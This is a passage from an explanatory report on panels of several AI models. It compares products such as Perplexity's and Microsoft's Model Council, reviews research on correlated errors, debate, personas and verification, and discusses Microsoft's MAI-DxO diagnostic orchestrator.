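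Further tests with two layers separated the effect of the number of answers from the effect of their variety. Qwen scored 61.3 per cent when it merged six answers from six different models, 56.7 with six answers from one model, and 47.8 with a single answer. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore came from having six answers, and the rest from using different models. A later method, Self-MoA, takes all the answers from one strong model, which challenges the value of mixing models. With mixed models, the score was slightly lower for three answers (58.0) than for two (58.8), although Wang and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with the number of answers.

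The choice of chair mattered more than either. The same six models supplied the answers each time, but the score ranged from 41.5 to 61.3 per cent depending on which of them wrote the final text. WizardLM, one of the six, scored 51.3 per cent alone, and the panel scored below that with three of the six possible chairs. All these models are now long out of date, but the comparison shows that a panel can do worse than its best member even when the chair reads that member's answer.

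### Two products called Model Council

Perplexity's Model Council and Microsoft's Council, which the menu in Researcher also calls Model Council, divide the chair's work differently.

In Perplexity's version, the user picks the three models, and CIOL gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples. Another model, which Thomson Reuters calls the chair, reads their answers. Reports vary slightly on what the user then receives. Mint describes a comparison table, with each full answer available to read. According to CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council Aims to Fix the Model Choice Problem*, the synthesiser resolves conflicts where it can and produces one answer that still marks where the models differ.

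According to CIOL, Perplexity's chair both merges the models' answers and maps their disagreements, so it has to select which disagreements to mention. In the extension-lead example, it might answer no without mentioning that one model answered yes. Thomson Reuters argues for designs that preserve disagreement because it considers agreement among models more dangerous than disagreement for someone who relies on AI for advice. Users can open the full answers, which partly solves the problem, but the product is meant to save them from reading three answers side by side.

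In Microsoft's version, a "judge model" summarises the two reports without merging them or picking a winner. As gauravanand explains, the summary covers differences of magnitude, framing and interpretation as well as outright contradictions. For instance, if one report forecast that a market would grow by 5 per cent and the other by 12, a summary that recorded only the direction would miss this disagreement.

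According to Microsoft's help page, the user decides whether to take one report or combine the two. With only two reports, there is no majority, and no third report to compare them with if they conflict. The summary can point out the conflict, but the user has to look at the evidence. This can be an advantage, because it removes the temptation to settle a factual question by counting votes.

Council costs about 2.5 times as much as a single model, probably mostly because it keeps both reports. If each report costs about as much as a single model's answer, the two account for 2 of that 2.5, and the remaining 0.5 would cover the third model's work of reading them and writing the summary. Customers don't pay the difference directly because Copilot is a subscription, but according to Axios the cost influences where Microsoft uses several models. Council also leaves the user with two long reports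 and a summary to read.

### Counting agreement in code reviews

A chair that maps the answers can be an ordinary program instead of a language model if the answers are regular enough to compare automatically. *The Star Chamber*, a 2026 article on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes a tool that does this for code review. The tool sends the code and the project's own rules to several models, by default Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each model returns a list of problems in a fixed format, with fields for severity, file and line, category, description and suggested fix.

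The tool then groups the problems by location and category and sorts them by how many models reported each one. Problems that every model found come first, then those that two or more found, then those that only one found. The fixed format makes this possible, since a program can't easily tell whether two paragraphs of free text describe the same bug. The tool may still list one bug as two separate observations if one model files it under "correctness" and another files it under "maintainability".

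In an early trial, the developer had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini review the tool's own code. All three reported that the program had no way to detect when a debate had converged, that it might expose secret access keys in its logs, and that it put too many functions in one file. Two also reported that it loaded outside modules without checking them, which could let in malicious code, and that a stalled model could block a review indefinitely. The developer judged all five findings legitimate.

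The models rated all three unanimous problems as medium severity. The one problem they rated high was the unchecked modules, which only two models reported. A programmer who worked through the list in order of agreement would have reached the most serious fault fourth. The developer recommends fixing unanimous findings first, but also notes that an observation from a single model is sometimes the most valuable.

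The trial is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because it ran in the tool's debate mode. In that mode, each model receives a summary of all the feedback after each round and then reviews the code again, so it may report a problem because the summary mentioned it. In the default mode, the models review the code once, separately, so three matching reports are stronger evidence of agreement.

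The Star Chamber advises on questions of judgement, such as whether a design is too complicated, and the programmer may overrule it. Other programs in the same project check fixed rules, such as a ban on storing passwords in the code, and can block a change until the programmer complies. The developer feared that a compulsory panel would slow work down and give the models' opinions false authority.

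### Why members answer separately and reviewers see no names

LLM Council, both Model Councils and the Star Chamber's default mode all have the members write their first answers without seeing anyone else's. This protects the value of agreement. Suppose each of three members has a 10 per cent chance of giving one particular wrong answer. If they work separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three give it is

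$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. If the second and third members read the first answer and copy it, the chance is one in ten. The chair sees three identical answers in both cases, but in the second case they are worth no more than one. Real models often make the same mistakes even when they work separately, so the true figure usually lies somewhere between these extremes.

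When members answer separately, the chair also sees a wider range of answers. If all three members in the cube puzzle had started from 18, the right answer might never have appeared. The drawback is that members cannot correct each other before their answers reach the chair. Mixture-of-Agents gets some of both benefits by having models in the first layer answer separately and letting models in every later layer read earlier answers. Working separately is also faster because the models can run at the same time, so each stage takes only as long as its slowest member.

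Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is meant to reduce bias. Models tend to favour their own output or that of related models, and a famous name might earn an answer more trust than its content deserves. The Star Chamber removes names from the summaries in its debate mode for a similar reason. Its developer worried that the other models would anchor on a remark attributed to Claude, agreeing or disagreeing with it instead of examining the argument. VirtusLab recommends hiding model names in any system where models grade work, and suggests removing the names of human staff as well.

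Even when names are removed from the answers, a model might recognise its own by the phrasing or the way it usually lays out a list. VirtusLab also mentions that models tend to prefer longer answers, and replacing names with letters doesn't prevent that.

LLM Council labels the answers with letters for the reviewers, who only advise, but shows the models' names to the chair, where anonymity matters most because the chair writes the final answer. Under the default settings, Gemini is the chair and knows which of the four answers came from Gemini. Names could help a chair that had good grounds to trust one model more on a given subject, but they also allow the favouritism that the letters were meant to prevent. Keeping the letters until the chair had finished would help guard against this and would also let the chair match each review to the answer it discusses.

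## Which errors can a mixed panel catch?

A panel can catch a mistake only if at least one member avoids it. Mixing base models makes this more likely, and the members' roles determine whether anyone notices that their answers differ.

### Six kinds of error

The table matches six common errors with the arrangement most likely to expose each. The examples come from the cube puzzle, the extension lead and the invented heart-drug trial in earlier sections.

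| Error | Example | What is most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The answer cites a second trial that never took place | A red team that can look up sources |
| Slip in reasoning | The cube's faces add up to 18 | Separate answers, or a checker that goes step by step |
| Omission | The answer doesn't say to unwind the extension lead | A chair that merges separate answers |
| Unexamined assumption | The trial's result also holds for patients over 75 | A red team told to list what the answer takes for granted |
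| One-sided framing | "Halves deaths", without the fact that deaths were rare | A red team that asks for the other side, or a chair that maps the answers |
| Overconfidence | The drug "will" save lives in older patients | A chair that reports disagreement, or a rule that the blue team must prove its claims |

The chairperson design is well suited to catching omissions. A chair can see that one member mentioned unwinding the lead and another did not, whereas a red team reads the draft and has to think of the missing point unaided. Assumptions are harder for a chair to catch, because if every member reads the question the same way, their answers won't differ on that point. A red team with the right instructions can question the drug's use in patients over 75 even if it would have made the same assumption itself.

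Overconfidence is hard to spot in a single answer. If three models separately forecast that a market will grow by 2, 5 and 12 per cent, the user learns more from the spread than from any one model's stated confidence.

Most research concerns invented facts and slips in reasoning, because test questions with known answers reveal both. Motger and colleagues found that general knowledge is the most common field for debate systems, and that some studies measure whether debate reduces invented facts. They also found that many other studies use mathematics to test whether a group can overcome one model's calculation errors. For the other four errors, which design catches which error is inferred mainly from how the designs work. An exchange can also create errors that no member started with, if a member gives up a correct answer.

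### Why disagreement works as an alarm

A panel in everyday use has no answer key, so its main warning of an error is disagreement among its members. If one model answers 18 and another 31, at least one is wrong, and the system has a reason to look further. If all of them answer 18, there is no other answer for members to vote for or a chair to consider, even if 18 is wrong. A red team can still object, but a red-team model that would have made the same mistake may approve the answer.

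Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and their errors are independent, so that one model's mistake says nothing about whether the others are wrong. The chance that all three are wrong, and the chance that at least two are, are

$$0.2^3 = 0.008 \qquad\qquad 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Now suppose that on 10 per cent of questions all three fail together, perhaps because they learned the same misconception, and that their errors are independent on the rest. For each model to be wrong on 20 per cent overall, it must fail on one-ninth of the remaining questions, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{9} = 0.2$. The same two chances become

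$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left[3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{8}{9} + \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3\right] \approx 0.131$$

| Percentage of questions | Independent errors | Shared failures on 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model is wrong | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| At least two are wrong | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| All three are wrong | 0.8 | 10.1 |
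| Some are right and some wrong | 48.0 | 26.7 |

When models share failures, the error rate of a majority vote rises by only about a quarter, but unanimous errors become more than twelve times as common. This matters most to a user who checks answers less carefully when the models agree. About 1 unanimous answer in 65 is wrong when errors are independent, compared with about 1 in 7 when failures are shared.

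These figures assume that when models fail together, they give the same wrong answer. That is reasonable if they share a misconception. But if a question is too hard for all of them, they might give three different wrong answers, and the disagreement would still show that there was an error.

The example is close to what researchers have measured. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes shared failure with the same model. If $\pi$ is the share of questions on which all models fail together, $\alpha_0$ is each model's error rate on the rest and $\alpha$ is its overall error rate, the correlation between two models' errors is

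$$\rho = \frac{\pi + (1-\pi)\alpha_0^2 - \alpha^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{81} - 0.04}{0.16} \approx 0.44$$

Chen measured how strongly errors were correlated among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions.

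### Do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models choose the same wrong answer. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on HuggingFace's, and more than 12,000 questions on each. For every pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

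On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, against 12.7 per cent by chance. Every pair on HuggingFace agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

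Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models may choose the same one without having learned it from the same source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate these causes. The cause hardly matters for a panel, because in both cases the models agree and no disagreement reveals the error.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. So models' errors also overlap on matters of judgement, although the human ratings are themselves subjective.

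*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger overlap in a specialist subject. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The assumption in the arithmetic is therefore too strong for some subjects and nearly right for others.

Agreement is harder to interpret when models are accurate, because good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

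$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Take two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions. Unrelated models would both be right on 64 per cent and would share a wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, which makes 65.3 per cent in all. If the two actually agree on 80 per cent, the score is $(0.80 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.42$. A score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

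Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. A panel of strong models will usually make fewer mistakes than a panel of weak ones, but its mistakes are less likely to cause disagreement.

A judge or red team can make the same mistake as the model it is checking, even if it is a different model. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges still showed this preference after adjusting for differences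 in accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

### What overlap does to a vote

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how real events had turned out, to settle bets on them. Each model was right about 82 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. But correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and the vote was right 82.93 per cent of the time, only about one percentage point more than a single model.

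Averaging has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough estimates of unknown quantities, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. When one model guesses too high and another too low, averaging cancels some of the error. But across 105 pairs of small models, the errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. The models tended to miss in the same direction, so averaging removed much less error than it would have if their errors had been unrelated.

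Adding more models helps less than the arithmetic of independent votes suggests. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that $n$ correlated voters are worth, measured by how much their vote share varies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation $\gamma$ of 0.44, as in the example, three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters. Adding more models can't raise that number above $1/0.44$, or about 2.3.

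*Odds Law* also distinguishes two kinds of shared influence. One kind makes the models less reliable on some questions but leaves each of them more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote still converges on the truth as models are added, but more slowly. The other kind, such as a common misconception, can make the models more likely to be wrong than right, and then some error remains however many models vote.

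*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much would remain. For models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, the error of an infinitely large majority vote is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.8)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation $\rho$ here is between the hidden tendencies that are assumed to produce the errors, and it is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. Most of the correlations measured between open models from different families lay between 0.24 and 0.85. At the low end, an infinite panel would still be wrong on about 4 per cent of questions. At the high end it would be wrong on 18 per cent, hardly better than the 20 per cent of a single model.

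### Questions that defeat every model

The relevant measure of unanimous error is how often all the models fail at once, which Chen calls $\beta$. If a system always returns one member's answer, whether it chooses by vote or by judge, its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$. A chair that writes a new answer could exceed this limit, but only by finding a solution that every member missed.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine $\beta$. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. In one case, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally common. All three are then wrong on 25 per cent of questions. In another case, either none or exactly two are wrong, and the four possible patterns are again equally common, so all three are never wrong together. In both cases, the correlation between every pair of models is zero.

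Chen therefore counted the shared failures directly. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1 per cent. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five, or 7.9 per cent. The counts are small, and the true rate for the mathematics problems could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a question that every model fails. A panel of three would have a higher $\beta$, because with fewer models there is less chance that at least one gets the question right.

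Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to the models with and without answer options. With options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7 per cent). The second figure is less certain because five AI judges marked the free answers, but the gap is large. With a few options and dozens of models, some model will usually pick the right letter, if only by luck. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often all the models on a panel fail together when they write reports or give advice.

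A panel can also fail even when one of its members is right. In the Colombian law study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Giving weaker models an equal vote may have caused some of the majority's errors.

Choosing the right model in advance is also difficult. Chen tested four programs that read a question and decided which of 15 models should answer it. None did appreciably better than sending every question to the best overall model, and the one based on GPT-5-mini did exactly that. A chair has more information because it reads the answers before choosing, but it still has to recognise when the minority is right.

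### Where the overlap comes from

Using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than comparable models from different companies did, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. On easier tests, Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. The study of rough estimates found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

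Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Putting both on a panel would have added almost no variety, so it is safer to measure how often candidate models fail together on questions with known answers than to rely on company names.

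Rising ability is the cause of shared errors with the broadest support. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among accurate models even after accounting for who made them, and Goel and colleagues found it using a different measure. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the trend probably isn't just a result of strong models failing only on the hardest questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later stage of training contributes to it. It also appeared to hold for Mamba models, which have a different internal design.

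Shared training data is a plausible explanation for shared errors, since developers draw on much of the same public text, but none of these studies isolates its effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists it as a possible cause, along with how the questions were written and mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the key's answers as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error across models by only 5.3 per cent, so a faulty key was not the main source of the shared errors.

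### The case for mixing models

The main evidence for mixing comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested debate formats on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that uniform panels usually did no better than a single model told to reason step by step. They then made one change, having the system choose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each message a member wrote.

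The table gives average scores for four formats. In Society of Mind, the format of Du and colleagues, the members are equals who read and revise one another's answers. The other three formats give the members different roles.

| Format | All GPT-4o-mini | All Llama 3.1 70B | Mixed | Mixed panel's lead over the better uniform panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Mind | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | +2.4 |
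| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved every format by 2.7 to 8.2 per cent over the average of the two uniform panels. A designer who already knew that GPT-4o-mini was the stronger model would compare the mixed panel with the GPT panel instead. On that comparison the gains are smaller, and AgentVerse does worse with a mixed panel. GPT-4o-mini working alone, step by step, averaged 77.0 on the same benchmarks, slightly more than any of the mixed panels.

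In the Society of Mind format, mixing usually helped on benchmarks where the two uniform panels had similar scores. The mixed panel beat both uniform panels on four of the five benchmarks where their scores were closest. On the other four, the uniform panels were more than six points apart, and the mixed panel always scored below the better one. On AGIEval, a set of questions from admission and professional exams, the uniform panels scored 64.3 and 62.2, and the mixed panel scored 70.1. On the competition problems in MATH, the uniform panels scored 75.4 and 57.3, and the mixed panel scored 71.1.

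Zhang and colleagues traced the gains to questions that only one of the two models could solve. The mixed panel also did badly, as expected, on questions that neither model could solve.

### The case for repeating the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, argue that a designer should usually take several answers from the best model instead of mixing different models. They compared this method, Self-MoA, with the Mixture-of-Agents system of Wang and colleagues, in which a chair merges answers from six different models. When they kept the same chair but gave it six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 59.1 to 65.7 per cent.

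Wang and colleagues found the opposite: answers from six different models beat six answers from one model. They didn't name the model they repeated, and Li and colleagues suspect that it was a weaker one. If so, the two results are compatible, and the benefit of repetition depends on which model is repeated.

Li and colleagues then measured how much the quality and variety of the answers each affected the result. They tested about 70 combinations of three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. Both quality and variety improved the result, but a typical difference in quality had 1.4 to 3.2 times the effect of a typical difference in variety. Adding a different model usually increases variety but lowers average quality, which is why mixing models often gave worse results.

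In each subject, six answers from that subject's specialist model beat all 13 mixtures. This comparison favours repetition, though, because it assumes that the subject is known in advance. When the system had to use the same panel for all three subjects, repeating the best all-round model scored 59.69 overall. Two of the 13 mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, but most scored lower.

Mixing models of similar quality didn't guarantee a gain either. On general knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.40 alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.16. Three answers from each, combined, scored 70.73, which was better than six from Qwen (69.01) but worse than six from Llama (71.27). In a further test, the chair first combined 30 answers from Qwen. Adding Llama then raised accuracy by about 2 per cent, while adding a model about five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 per cent.

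### When each approach works

In a newer study, Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points worse on the easier tests and 10 points worse on the harder one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

When Chen instead chose models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and the mixed panel led in all 60 splits of the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. On competition mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike, the lead shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

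Sampling one model repeatedly and mixing different models correct different mistakes. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, comparing several of its answers will often expose the errors in the other three. If it fails every time because of something it never learned, it will keep making the same mistake, and only a model that learned the point can help. That model will also make its own mistakes, which can outweigh its contribution if it is much weaker overall. Mixing therefore makes most sense for models of similar quality that fail on different questions. It is also reasonable when the designer can't tell which model is best. If one model is clearly better at the task, sampling it repeatedly is usually safer.

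Neither approach helps much when every member lacks the same piece of information. In one case in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, a member changed its answer to a survey question after another pointed out how people ordinarily read the question, which the first had not considered. Such cases were rare, and mixing model families did not make members noticeably more likely to change their answers. The paper suggests that members who start from the same prompt and similar knowledge have little to tell one another. It recommends giving them different information or tools, but leaves testing this to later work. In the heart-drug example, a member with the full trial report could see that nobody over 75 took part, and would probably do more to correct the assumption about older patients than another model given only the shared summary.

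## Which model should take which role?

Three models can fill the roles of blue team, red team and chair in six ways. Most published systems run every role on one model, which avoids the choice. Motger and colleagues surveyed 151 systems and found uniform panels in 81.5 per cent and mixed panels in 27.8 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because systems tried both ways count twice. The most common special roles were judges (38.4 per cent of systems), summarisers (21.9 per cent) and leaders, which decide who speaks when (17.2 per cent). One model may hold several of these roles.

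Motger and colleagues warn that a mixed panel may do better because of a capable member rather than the debate. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, for example, panels that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama usually beat uniform panels, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored slightly higher than any of them.

A newer experiment points to the same problem. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved three models (Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral Large) between roles on 448 graduate-level science questions. They used the two-sided, judged debate from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* and a second format. In the second, each member reasons by a different method, such as working step by step or writing a program.

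| Who fills the roles | Two sides and a judge (% correct) | Three reasoning methods (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in all roles | 44.64 | 50.45 |
| Nova in all roles | 52.46 | 54.46 |
| Claude in all roles | 54.24 | 58.93 |
| Three random assignments | 50.67, 52.23, 55.58 | 53.57, 58.26, 60.27 |
| Best-rated model for each role, question by question | 59.15 | 66.29 |

In both formats, every random assignment beat the all-Pixtral panel, but only one in three beat the all-Claude panel. If Pixtral had been the only baseline, the gain would have seemed to come from mixing models, even though Claude alone could have produced it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) similarly found that, on logic puzzles, the members' accuracy before the debate was the strongest predictor of the result, and that mixed teams with weaker or overconfident members did worse than strong mixed teams.

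### Several models, or one model with several personas?

Personas are easy to set up, since they need only a few lines of instructions and one supplier. Whether they help depends on whether the designer wants a range of views or a correct answer.

Personas widen the range of views. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a one-sentence description of an occupation produced most of the gain in opinion diversity on most of the seven models tested. Longer descriptions added little and sometimes reduced diversity. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates the effect of personas from the effect of using several models. It compares a Qwen model without personas, the same model with personas, and five models with personas. In the modes of interaction it reports, variety rose when personas were added and rose again when more models were added. However, the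 interaction policy also changed when personas were added, so personas may not explain all of the first rise.

The evidence on whether distinct personas improve accuracy is mixed. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) kept the same pool of three small models and changed only the personas. On school mathematics, distinct personas raised the accuracy of a vote by 0.8 to 4.0 points, depending on the size of the panel. In a debate among eight members, they raised accuracy from 75.4 to 85.7 per cent. But eight members who voted without distinct personas scored 90.5, so the personas recovered only part of what the debate had lost. The scores move in steps of about 0.8 points, which would fit a test of 126 questions, and on such a test a gain of 3.2 points is four questions.

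*MARS* (2025) tested personas on reviewers, whose role is closer to a red team's. Telling reviewers to be conservative or aggressive didn't improve results, except marginally on a general knowledge test. The paper suggests that the models' randomness already made the reviews different. Aggressive reviewers also often criticised correct answers, which could lead the model that combined the reviews to change those answers. A persona that gives a model something different to look for may therefore be more useful than one that only makes it harsher, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

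Mixing base models has limits too, even for criticism, because a second model adds less variety than a second human reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. It found that two criticisms, one from each of two reviews of the same paper, made the same point 20.9 per cent of the time when different AI models wrote the reviews and 3.4 per cent of the time when different people did.

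### MAI-DxO: five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), announced in June 2025, shows how far roles can go without separate models. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had a single model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
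- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger acts as devil's advocate, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests when they would give the same information.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After the five have discussed the case, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

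The test uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the requested medical test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Another model then grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. Each visit costs $300, plus the price of the medical tests.

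| Diagnostician | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9 | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels on o3, combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

With o3, a single panel without a budget cut costs by 40 per cent and solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, though the gain in cases solved was not statistically significant. The significant gain, to 85.5 per cent accuracy, came from running several panels and choosing among their diagnoses, so it includes the benefit of repeated attempts. Weaker models gained more from the roles, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

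The comparison with physicians is less informative than the fourfold difference suggests. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the model scores in the table cover all 304 (the models did slightly better on those 56). Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, so they might refer such patients to specialists. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, acknowledge that the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI. None of the patients was healthy, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there. King and Nori describe MAI-DxO as a research demonstration not approved for clinical use.

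The study does not show how much Dr. Challenger contributed on its own. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, which they credit to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger jointly. In the case they describe most fully, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the right diagnosis for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis first raised the possibility of a toxin.

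The study's five configurations differ in budget, number of panels and whether they may order tests, but all of them include Dr. Challenger. The prompt for o3 alone was also very short, with no advice to track hypotheses or weigh costs. To isolate the challenger's effect, researchers would need to run the same panel without it. They could also give one model all five duties without the personas, which would show whether the personas matter.

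### How strong should the critic be, and from which family?

A weak critic is cheap to run and may be good enough where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in a sudoku. A stronger critic can catch mistakes that the author model does not recognize. A critic from another model family may be less likely to share the author's misconceptions.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models both as solvers and as checkers that mark an answer correct or incorrect. Their main measure is how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the solver's answers overall:

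$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{solver's accuracy}$$

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right. A checker accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 73 per cent are right, a gain of 13 points. A checker that shares the solver's misconceptions might accept the same 54 right answers but 36 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 90 accepted answers are right, which is 60 per cent, the same as without the check.

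Gains were largest when solver and checker came from different families, smaller within a family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Stronger models were worse at checking their own work but better at checking that of other families. This may be because newer models already check themselves as they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions, but in 1 to 2 per cent of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

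Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where the checker needs to know the fact. A weak critic is therefore easier to justify for checking a sudoku than for checking a drug dose.

Part of the cross-family advantage may be an artefact of which solvers were compared. A strong model checking its own work has few errors to remove, whereas the cross-family averages include many weaker solvers, which make more mistakes and perhaps ones that are easier to spot. The checkers only accepted or rejected answers, so the results also don't show which models write the most useful criticism.

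Song (2026) tested written criticism in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. When reviewers saw only the finished piece, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0, Claude in a new session 28.6, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0. None of the other three differed significantly from Claude.

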